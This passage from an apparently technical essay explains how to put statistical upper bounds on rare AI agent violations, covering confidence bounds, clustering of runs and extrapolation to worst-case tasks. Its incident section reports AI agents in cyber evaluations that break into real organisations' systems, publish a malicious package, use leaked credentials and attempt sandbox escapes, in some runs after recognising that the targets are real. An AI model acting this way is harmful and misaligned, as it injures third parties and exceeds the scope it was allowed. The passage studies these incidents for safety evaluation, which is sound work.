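| Clopper-Pearson | 0.030% | 0.063% |
| Chernoff, relative-entropy form | 0.030% | 0.077% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.086% | 0.144% |
| Hoeffding | 1.22% | 1.24% |

The differences come from the variance. The violation indicator has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At a violation rate of 0.02%, the variance is 1,250 times smaller, so the observed average fluctuates about 35 times less. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for a variance of 1/4. If 5,000 of the 10,000 runs contained violations, Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson would nearly agree, with upper bounds of 51.2% and 50.8%. But to show a rate below 0.1%, a tester using Hoeffding needs 1.5 million clean runs instead of about 3,000.

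*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares these bounds in simulations and recommends always using the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses. It also warns against the textbook normal approximation, which fails too often when the rate is low. For example, at a true rate of 0.01%, 37% of tests with 10,000 runs contain no violation, and the approximation then gives an upper bound of zero.

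For graded losses, the empirical Bernstein bound is a reasonable choice, though its constants are loose. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that in large samples the Maurer-Pontil interval is about 11% longer than necessary. All these methods require a known maximum loss. Bates and colleagues prove that without a cap or some other restriction on the losses, no finite sample yields a useful upper bound on the average. A firm that wants to bound the average financial cost of its agent's mistakes must therefore first cap what one run can cost.

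### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times with new runs, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this agent's rate lies below this bound, which can be very different from 95%.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate agents with 3,000 runs each, releases those with no violations, and publishes an upper bound of 0.1% on each released agent's violation rate. Ten candidates have a violation rate of 0.001% and the other 990 have a rate of 0.12%. Nearly all of the ten pass, and so do about 27 of the 990, by luck. About 27 of the 37 published bounds are therefore wrong, even though the procedure failed in only about 27 of 1,000 tests, well within the 5% error rate allowed at 95% confidence.

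Calculating the probability that an agent's rate is below 0.1% requires a *prior*, a distribution that states how plausible each rate was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results into a *posterior*. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 clean runs give a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which matches the rule of three. But this prior gives a 50% chance that the agent commits violations in more than half its runs, which is implausible for a product about to be released. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and lowers the 95% upper bound to 0.064%.

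Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use their prior knowledge. Their main example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old contrast agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and with a prior centred on that figure, the 95% point of the posterior falls to 0.11%. For a software agent, analysts could similarly centre the prior on its predecessor's violation rate, but this is risky because a new model can fail in ways the old one never did.

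They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder, whereas using their posterior mean gives 5.3%. A tester who uses the upper bound on a judge's false-alarm rate will likewise underestimate the chance that a flagged run contains a real violation.

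Winkler and colleagues are right about decisions within a firm, where the people who choose the prior bear the consequences. In a published guarantee, the developer would choose the prior and also benefit from a low figure. A confidence bound avoids this conflict of interest, so it is the better choice for published guarantees, provided that readers don't mistake it for a posterior.

### Stopping early, fixing and choosing the best

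The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the tester stops as soon as the Clopper-Pearson bound drops below 0.1%. The tester would stop after about 3,000 runs with no violations, 4,750 with one, 6,300 with two, or 7,750 with three. The chance of stopping at the first of these points is 5%, as intended, but the chance of stopping at one of the four is about 11%. A tester who can keep adding runs indefinitely is certain to stop eventually and publish a false bound.

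*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the same effect in rankings of language models. The experiment simulated six models of equal ability and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Fixed-sample methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced a wrong ranking in 30% to 51% of simulations. With a single planned check, the same methods erred in under 4%, so the repeated checking caused the errors.

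Retesting after each fix similarly weakens the guarantee. Say a developer responds to each violation by changing the system prompt and starting again with 3,000 fresh runs. If none of the changes lowers the violation rate from 0.1%, each attempt still has a 5% chance of showing no violations, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts shows none is 40%. Rerunning the same 3,000 tasks is worse, because the developer has fixed the agent on exactly those tasks, so a result with no violations is weak evidence about new ones.

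Selecting among checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, can make a false bound likely. If 100 checkpoints all have a violation rate of 0.1% and each is tested on its own 3,000 runs, about five will show no violations. The developer can pick one of those and report a bound just under 0.1%, although it is no safer than the other 99.

The simplest way to correct for selecting a checkpoint is to test it again on new runs and report only the second result. If that is impractical, the developer can divide α among the candidates. The chance that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, even if the results are correlated. Statisticians call this the *union bound*, and Maurer and Pontil use it to make their inequality hold for every member of a finite set at once. With 100 checkpoints, each bound gets α = 0.05%,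 and 3,000 runs without a violation then give an upper bound of 0.25% instead of 0.1%. The developer must count all 100 checkpoints, including the ones that looked bad.

*agent-risk* (2026), which assesses changes to agents, also splits the error level, setting Clopper-Pearson limits on two quantities at half the level each so that both limits hold together. A developer who plans at most ten attempts at a fix can test each at α = 0.5%, which raises the number of clean runs needed per attempt from about 3,000 to 5,300.

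A *confidence sequence* is the right tool for a tester who wants to watch the results and stop at any time. It gives a bound after every run, and with probability at least 95% all of these bounds are correct at once. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confidence sequences because evaluators want to stop paying for queries once the answer is clear. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes an easy way to build one, by allowing an error probability of 6α/(π²*n*²) for the bound after the *n*th run. These probabilities add up to α over an endless test. With α = 0.05 and Clopper-Pearson bounds, two violations in 10,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.28% on the violation rate, more than four times the fixed-sample figure. A tester who plans beforehand to look only ten times gets 0.093%.

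A better method tests the claim that the rate is at least *R* by betting against it. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets about half the current capital on each run being clean. A clean run multiplies the capital by 1 + *R*/2, and a violation multiplies it by (1 + *R*)/2. If the claim is true, these bets are fair at best, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore reject the claim at 95% confidence as soon as the capital reaches 20 units. For *R* = 0.1%, this takes about 6,000 clean runs, and each violation adds about 1,400 more.

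After 10,000 runs with two violations, the betting method rejects every violation rate above 0.088%. This bound is modestly higher than the 0.063% obtained when the number of runs is fixed in advance, but it allows testing to stop at any time. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a related bound that adjusts the stakes as results come in.

### Two attempts to certify language models

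Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the Clopper-Pearson method to conversations in which a user tries to extract dangerous information. For each of 68 scenarios about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, they prepared 100 related but less blatant questions. A program drew sequences of five questions in four ways. One way was to pick questions at random and sometimes add a jailbreak, a text meant to disable the model's refusals. Another was to move closer to the dangerous target after the model answered and back off after it refused. For each scenario and each way of drawing, they ran 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any response in each conversation was catastrophic.

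The 95% intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% of error at each end. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks, the median interval ran from 72% to 94%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological scenarios, it ran from 0.1% to 10.6%. The lowest upper bound among the main results was 7.1%, for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime.

That 7.1% is what the zero-violation formula gives for 50 clean conversations, 1 − 0.025^(1/50), so a perfectly safe model would have scored no better. Fifty conversations can show that a model is dangerous, but they are far too few to show that it is safe. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.1% would take almost 3,700 clean conversations per scenario. The medians also summarize about 1,600 intervals, each with a 5% chance of error, so up to about 80 may miss the true value. This hardly affects the medians, but it matters when picking out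 a model's single worst scenario.

A bound of 7.1% also applies only to conversations drawn at random. A hundred questions can form about nine billion sequences of five different questions, and more than 600 million of those sequences could succeed without exceeding the bound.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Its new bounds are all lower bounds, which hold with certainty instead of 95% confidence. Its upper bounds are ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds.

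The method treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token, with a probability given by the model. A search uses patterns in the model's internal activations to follow the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Once a partial response counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too, so the search adds the probability of the whole branch to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful response, because it omits only the harmful responses that the search has not found. The bound remains valid if the activations guide the search poorly, though it is then weaker.

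In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed substances. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response. At one setting, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 0.00006%, while the Clopper-Pearson upper bound was 4.9%. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. Across the paper's experiments, the upper bounds range from 3.8% to 28.4%, because 1,000 tokens allow only about 10 to 100 complete responses.

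A positive lower bound proves that a model can produce the harmful output, which helps a developer who wants to find and remove it. A guarantee against side effects needs an upper bound. In principle, the same tree could provide one by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from one. But harmless responses are usually so numerous, and each so improbable, that a search would cover almost none of their total probability. For an agent, the tree would also have to include what files and servers return. The model does not supply probabilities for this, so the method could work only in a simulated environment whose outputs the tester can predict.

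## Dependent runs and risk concentrated in a few tasks

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the tester draws a fresh task for every run. Testers rarely do, because a realistic task with its own environment takes a lot of work to write, while running it again takes only computing time. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia (*「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*).

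Suppose the rental firm runs its agent 3,000 times on one cancellation request, from a customer with one booking, and finds no violations. These runs sample the model's random choices 3,000 times but include only one task, so the upper bound of 0.1% is valid only for that request. It does not cover requests from customers with two bookings, for example.

### Effective sample size

A *cluster* is a group of runs that share something that affects the chance of a violation, such as the task. Let *p*ᵢ be the violation rate on task *i*, and let *p* be the average of these rates over the task distribution. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

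ρ = Var(*p*ᵢ) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

It is 0 if every task has the same rate, and 1 if every task either always or never produces a violation.

If the tester runs each task *m* times, any two runs of the same task have correlation ρ. Each run therefore brings its own variance plus a share ρ of that variance for each of the *m* − 1 other runs in its cluster. Compared with the same number of independent runs, the variance of the observed rate grows by the *design effect*, a term from survey sampling:

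1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. With *n* tasks, it cannot exceed *n*/ρ, however often the tester repeats each task.

In the earlier rental firm example, 1% of requests come from customers with two bookings, and the agent errs on 10% of those requests. Therefore *p* is 0.1%, Var(*p*ᵢ) is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099, and ρ is about 0.1. The table shows four ways to divide 3,000 runs among randomly chosen requests.

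| Requests × runs of each | Effective sample size | Chance of no violations | 95% upper bound from a clean test, valid for any ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 300 × 10 | about 1,590 | 14% | 0.99% |
| 30 × 100 | about 280 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 1 × 3,000 | about 10 | 99% | 95% |

A tester who ignores clustering would publish a bound of 0.0998% after any clean test. That bound is just below the true rate, so the third column is the chance of publishing a false bound. That chance should be at most 5%.

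The last column counts each request as a single observation, however many times it was run. An agent is at least as likely to commit a violation somewhere in *m* runs of a request as in one run, so an upper bound on the share of requests that show any violation is also an upper bound on the average violation rate. Repeated runs add no information if each request either always or never goes wrong, and a tester who has seen no violations cannot rule that out. With no violations, every request has the same result, so ρ cannot be estimated from the data.

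### How strongly runs cluster in practice

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for agents by running most of their models 64 times on each question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across several documents. They used 50 FRAMES questions, so each model's 3,200 runs gave about as much information as 70 to 100 independent runs. These figures are for task success, and the correlation for violations could be quite different.

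They also work out how to divide a fixed budget of runs among tasks. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of one task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. New tasks are better than repeated runs until the tester runs out of tasks. The same paper gives a simpler error formula that divides by the total number of runs, but for a random sample of tasks this formula is right only if ρ is zero.

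Even a small correlation matters when there are many repeats. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9 with ten samples per prompt and 3.4 with 25. One of Kaur's examples is a test of Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five samples of each. At the same ρ, its 1,640 responses would be equivalent to about 1,170 independent ones.

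Different wordings of a task belong in one cluster too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them. In one of its measurements, treating the rows of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Agent tests can have even larger clusters, because dozens of tasks may share a simulated company or network settings.

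When a test does find violations, standard methods can account for clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a perfectly correlated cluster as one observation and an uncorrelated one as separate runs. The software library *evalci* (2026) gets a similar result by resampling whole clusters. Both methods fail for very safe agents. If no run contains a violation, no resample does either, and both methods estimate an error of zero.

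They also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) puts the usual minimum at about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, hypothesis tests with a nominal error rate of 5% err 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated tests in which each task had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. This is a good reason to use the Bayesian method when a test has a moderate number of failures, but in a test with none, its intervals would depend heavily on the prior for ρ.

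### The average and the rate on each task

Two agents can both have an average violation rate of 0.1% over 1,000 equally common tasks even if their violations are distributed differently. Suppose Agent A has a rate of 0.1% on every task, while Agent B always commits a violation when exporting the customer list and never on the other 999 tasks. A tester who draws a task at random for every run cannot tell them apart, and the bound on the average is equally valid for both.

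Suppose 1,000 offices each use the agent for one task, a different one in each office, once per working day. Over 250 working days, each office using agent A has a 22% chance of at least one violation. With agent B, 999 offices have no violations, and the office that exports the customer list has 250. A published bound of 0.2% would be true of the average but useless to that office.

Agent B is easier to repair because the developer can block exports, but its average violation rate is less stable. If exports become ten times as common, the rate rises to about 1%, while agent A's doesn't change. Agent B's flaw is also easier to miss. A tester who picks 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random and runs each one 30 times has a 90% chance of leaving out the export task and finding no violations.

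Repeating tasks is the right way to bound the rate on each one, but it takes many more runs. Showing at 95% confidence that the average rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs on fresh tasks. Showing at the same confidence that each of 100 particular tasks has a rate below 1% takes 757 clean runs per task using the union bound, or about 76,000 in all. A firm whose agent performs a short, fixed list of jobs might reasonably do that many runs, but nobody can list every task a general coding agent might be given.

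### Six runs among 141,006

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The report covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

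All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environments. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look.

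In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same task. The fictional target shared its name with a real company. After failing to find the flag in the simulated target, the agent found the real company online and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

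In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database. In the sixth run, an internal research model that could no longer reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

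Six in 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the interval treats the records as independent runs of one agent on tasks from one distribution, which they were not.

### What is wrong with the interval

The four Opus 4.7 runs shared a task and the coincidence of names that led the agent to a real company, so they are closer to one event than to four. Counting tasks would be better. Three tasks led to break-ins, but the reports do not give the number of distinct tasks. If, for illustration, Anthropic had run each task 500 times on average, there would have been about 280 tasks, and break-ins would have occurred on 1.1% of them, with an interval from 0.2% to 3.1%. The uncertainty about how often a task leads to a break-in can therefore be far greater than the interval of 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs suggests.

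These runs may also have affected one another. In the real company's system, the agent came across accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Nobody restores a stranger's production system before each run, as a tester can with a simulated database, so changes made in one run can still be present in later ones.

All six runs also belong to one larger cluster, because they took place in environments from one partner with one kind of misconfiguration. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If a second partner had made the same mistake, the count of incidents might have been much higher. The records contain only one partner whose mistake led to break-ins, so they provide very little evidence about how often such mistakes happen. A formula that takes only the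 numbers of runs and violations as inputs cannot make up for this lack of evidence.

The count was also incomplete, because the July review's automated search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that is investigating the incidents. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

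In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information.

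Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The September figure is lower because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in of this kind was much less likely, or impossible, not because the agents were safer.

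Less severe cases kept appearing as the review continued. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the October disclosures, which included Claude submitting real forms by mistake and exploiting a flaw in a university server to finish a calculation. Many of these cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Most of the break-ins did too, in the sense that the agent had lost its target or failed to get what it needed from it. An agent seems to be far more dangerous when it cannot finish its task but can reach outside systems than when it is doing an ordinary job.

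### Rates within the dangerous situation

Like its test on truncated Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's replication of the incidents measures how often a model does harm once it is in a dangerous situation. The company built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Even if the runs were independent, each of the last two figures would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

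Two other simulated scenarios gave very different results for the same models.

| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in an impossible capture-the-flag task | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempted sandbox escape in coding and data tasks | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's average could be almost anything between 0% and 82%, depending on how often each scenario appears. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 score the same in the first scenario but not in the second, so the choice of tasks can also change how two models compare. Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven real runs but scored only 22% in the capture-the-flag scenario, which is another reason not to treat the number of incidents as a measure of a model's tendencies.

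Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. The model that plays out the scenarios tries to elicit misbehaviour, so the figures are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model also described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it called the infrastructure real but took the people it met for bots or actors. These descriptions were broadly correct, since the exercise was a simulation. But in the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation, so the 82% can't be dismissed because the model described the situation as fake. A later section discusses how a model's recognition of tests affects the results.

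Actions within a run can also be dependent. Anthropic restarted the internal research model from the point where it had recognised a real company and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these restarts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is the case. Another experiment suggests some correlation. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of trials when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

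### Extrapolating to the worst tasks

If risk is concentrated in a few tasks, a small test will probably miss the worst of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky the missed tasks are from the tasks in the test. They use a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can reveal that one query is a thousand times more likely than another to produce the behaviour, even if neither has done so yet, whereas a single response shows only whether the behaviour occurred.

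Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. In a deployment with *n* queries, the worst one should have a probability of roughly Q(*n*). With 1,000 test queries one can estimate Q(100) directly, and Q(1,000) poorly, but not Q(100,000). To extrapolate, the method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, the top end of the distribution is then a straight line:

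ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting S(ψ) to 1/*n* and converting back gives a power law, where *C* is a constant:

−ln Q(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(1/*a*)

Suppose the exponent makes the logarithm halve whenever *n* grows tenfold. If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, then one in 1,000 exceeds 1%, one in 10,000 exceeds 10%, and one in 100,000 exceeds about 32%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably find no failures, yet a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain one that fails about a third of the time.

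The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, so they did not need to sample many responses. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases.

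They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query leads to a bad outcome, can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 500,000 independent queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a bad outcome, the aggregate risk is over 99%. Forecasts of aggregate risk made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 20 on average.

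In another experiment, which comes closer to an agent's side effects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under varying system prompts. One option in each question was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test had raised that probability above one half. A limitation noted in the paper is that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does on open-ended tasks.

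The forecasts depend heavily on the assumed tail. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method, fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. They used both methods on the same data to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that no test query had reached. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, and the normal ones by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A tester can't check the choice of tail without collecting the larger sample that the method is supposed to replace.

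For this reason the forecast is not an upper confidence bound, and it has no stated error rate. It also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and its longest extrapolations went about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. To measure the elicitation probabilities for an agent, the tester would have to repeat each task many times, because no single calculation gives the chance that a long run ends in a deleted table. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries once they are clearly not among the worst.

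The method works best when the worst tasks are more extreme versions of tasks in the test, such as slightly more persuasive requests for the same information. The Irregular environments did not fit this pattern, because an agent in a properly sealed exercise has no chance of breaking into a real company. The ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test of sealed exercises would all be zero, so a line fitted to them could not predict what happens when someone leaves the network open.

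## How much testing a very low rate requires

A tester who wants an upper confidence bound on rare violations has to do more runs, because extrapolating from a small test does not give one. The number of runs depends on the rate the developer wants to claim. At ten million runs a day, as in the earlier example, even a rate of one in a billion means about one violation every 100 days.

Aviation regulators have long required rates that low, usually fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

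### The argument that testing alone is not enough

Engineers worked out the argument in the early 1990s for software that controls aircraft and reactors. It has four premises:

1. The only evidence about the failure rate is the record of test runs.
2. A record of *n* runs without a failure supports an upper bound of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence (the rule of three), and nothing lower.
3. The application requires a rate of at most *R*, so the test needs at least 3/*R* clean runs.
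4. Nobody can carry out that many runs before having to decide whether to release the software.

If all four hold, testing alone cannot establish the required rate, even for software that meets it.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the best-known figures for the fourth premise. Its example is a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten copies at once, about the most that anyone could afford, would reduce this to 114,155 years. With a requirement ten times laxer, 10⁻⁹ per hour, testing one copy would still take 114,000 years.

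Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how long the software will keep working. If the observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a clean test of length *t*₀, the chance that a further period of length *t* will also be clean is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. For an agent, 3,000 clean runs give an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. The prior behind these figures is admittedly unrealistic. Confidence bounds are no more encouraging, because if the true rate is at the upper bound of 3/*n* after *n* clean runs, the chance of another *n* clean runs is only 5%.

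Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't avoid the need for very long tests, because frequent faults show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system where, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of another program and estimated that it would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

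American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. These distances rule out testing for deaths but not for injuries, which are about 70 times as common and would need only a few million miles.

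### What the runs would cost

The totals in the table are based on the assumptions that a run costs $1 in model and computing charges and takes ten minutes, and that the tester operates 1,000 copies of the agent at once. The total cost is proportional to the assumed price per run.

| Rate to show at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one contains a violation | Cost of the clean runs | Time for the clean runs |
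|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,700 | $3,000 | 30 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | $3 million | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | $3 billion | 57 years |

These figures are minimums, because the agent also has to pass the test. An agent whose true rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of a clean test. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about 1/28 of the target.

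At one cent per run, the runs in the last row would cost $30 million, which is probably not the main obstacle for a large developer, and running more copies would shorten the 57 years. Checking the results is harder to scale. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, three billion runs produce three million false alarms. A person who spends five minutes on each would need about 125 working years. Butler and Finelli noticed the same problem with flight software, where deciding whether an answer is right often takes longer than computing it. The tester also needs billions of different tasks, since repeating a task adds little information about the others.

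### Copies and simulation

Flight computers are expensive and have to run in real time, whereas a developer can copy an agent at will. Butler and Finelli concede that fast testing would change their conclusion. A system that receives one input a month in service, but that a tester can feed ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing to reach their target. They set such systems aside because a flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second in service. An agent falls between these cases, because a simulator can skip the wait for a customer's reply or for the end of Railway's 48-hour delay, but the model's own computing takes as long as in real use.

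For agents, then, the fourth premise is much weaker than it was for aircraft, but the tester has to show that the simulator behaves like the real environment. Suppose that a share *u* of real runs reaches a situation that the simulator omits or gets wrong. Littlewood and Strigini's cautious rule is to count every case in which such an assumption is false as a failure. The bound on the real violation rate is then the bound from simulation plus *u*. To claim a bound of one in a million, the tester must show that *u* is below one in a million, which takes about three million real runs.

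The rule is stricter than necessary, since an agent won't do harm in every situation that the simulator gets wrong. If it does harm in 1% of them, *u* can be 100 times larger. But we cannot estimate that percentage from simulated runs. For example, a simulation of Railway based on what Crane believed about the PocketOS token would have rejected the request to delete the volume, so the agent could have sent that request in every run without a recorded violation.

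### Starting from prior evidence

The first premise can also be challenged, because a developer usually knows something about an agent before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the conclusion can then depend almost entirely on this prior knowledge. In their example, an assessor wants an even chance that the software will survive a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. Under one prior that gives an even chance after the test, the chance was already 46% before it.

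Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which limits how much an assessor can assume. The assessor states only the one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior, and then uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the rental firm wants to claim a violation rate below 0.1%. Its engineers aimed for 0.001% and have grounds to be 90% confident that they achieved it. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves which prior gives the lowest confidence after a test with no violations. That prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly 0.001%, the worst rate that still meets the engineers' goal, and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to pass.

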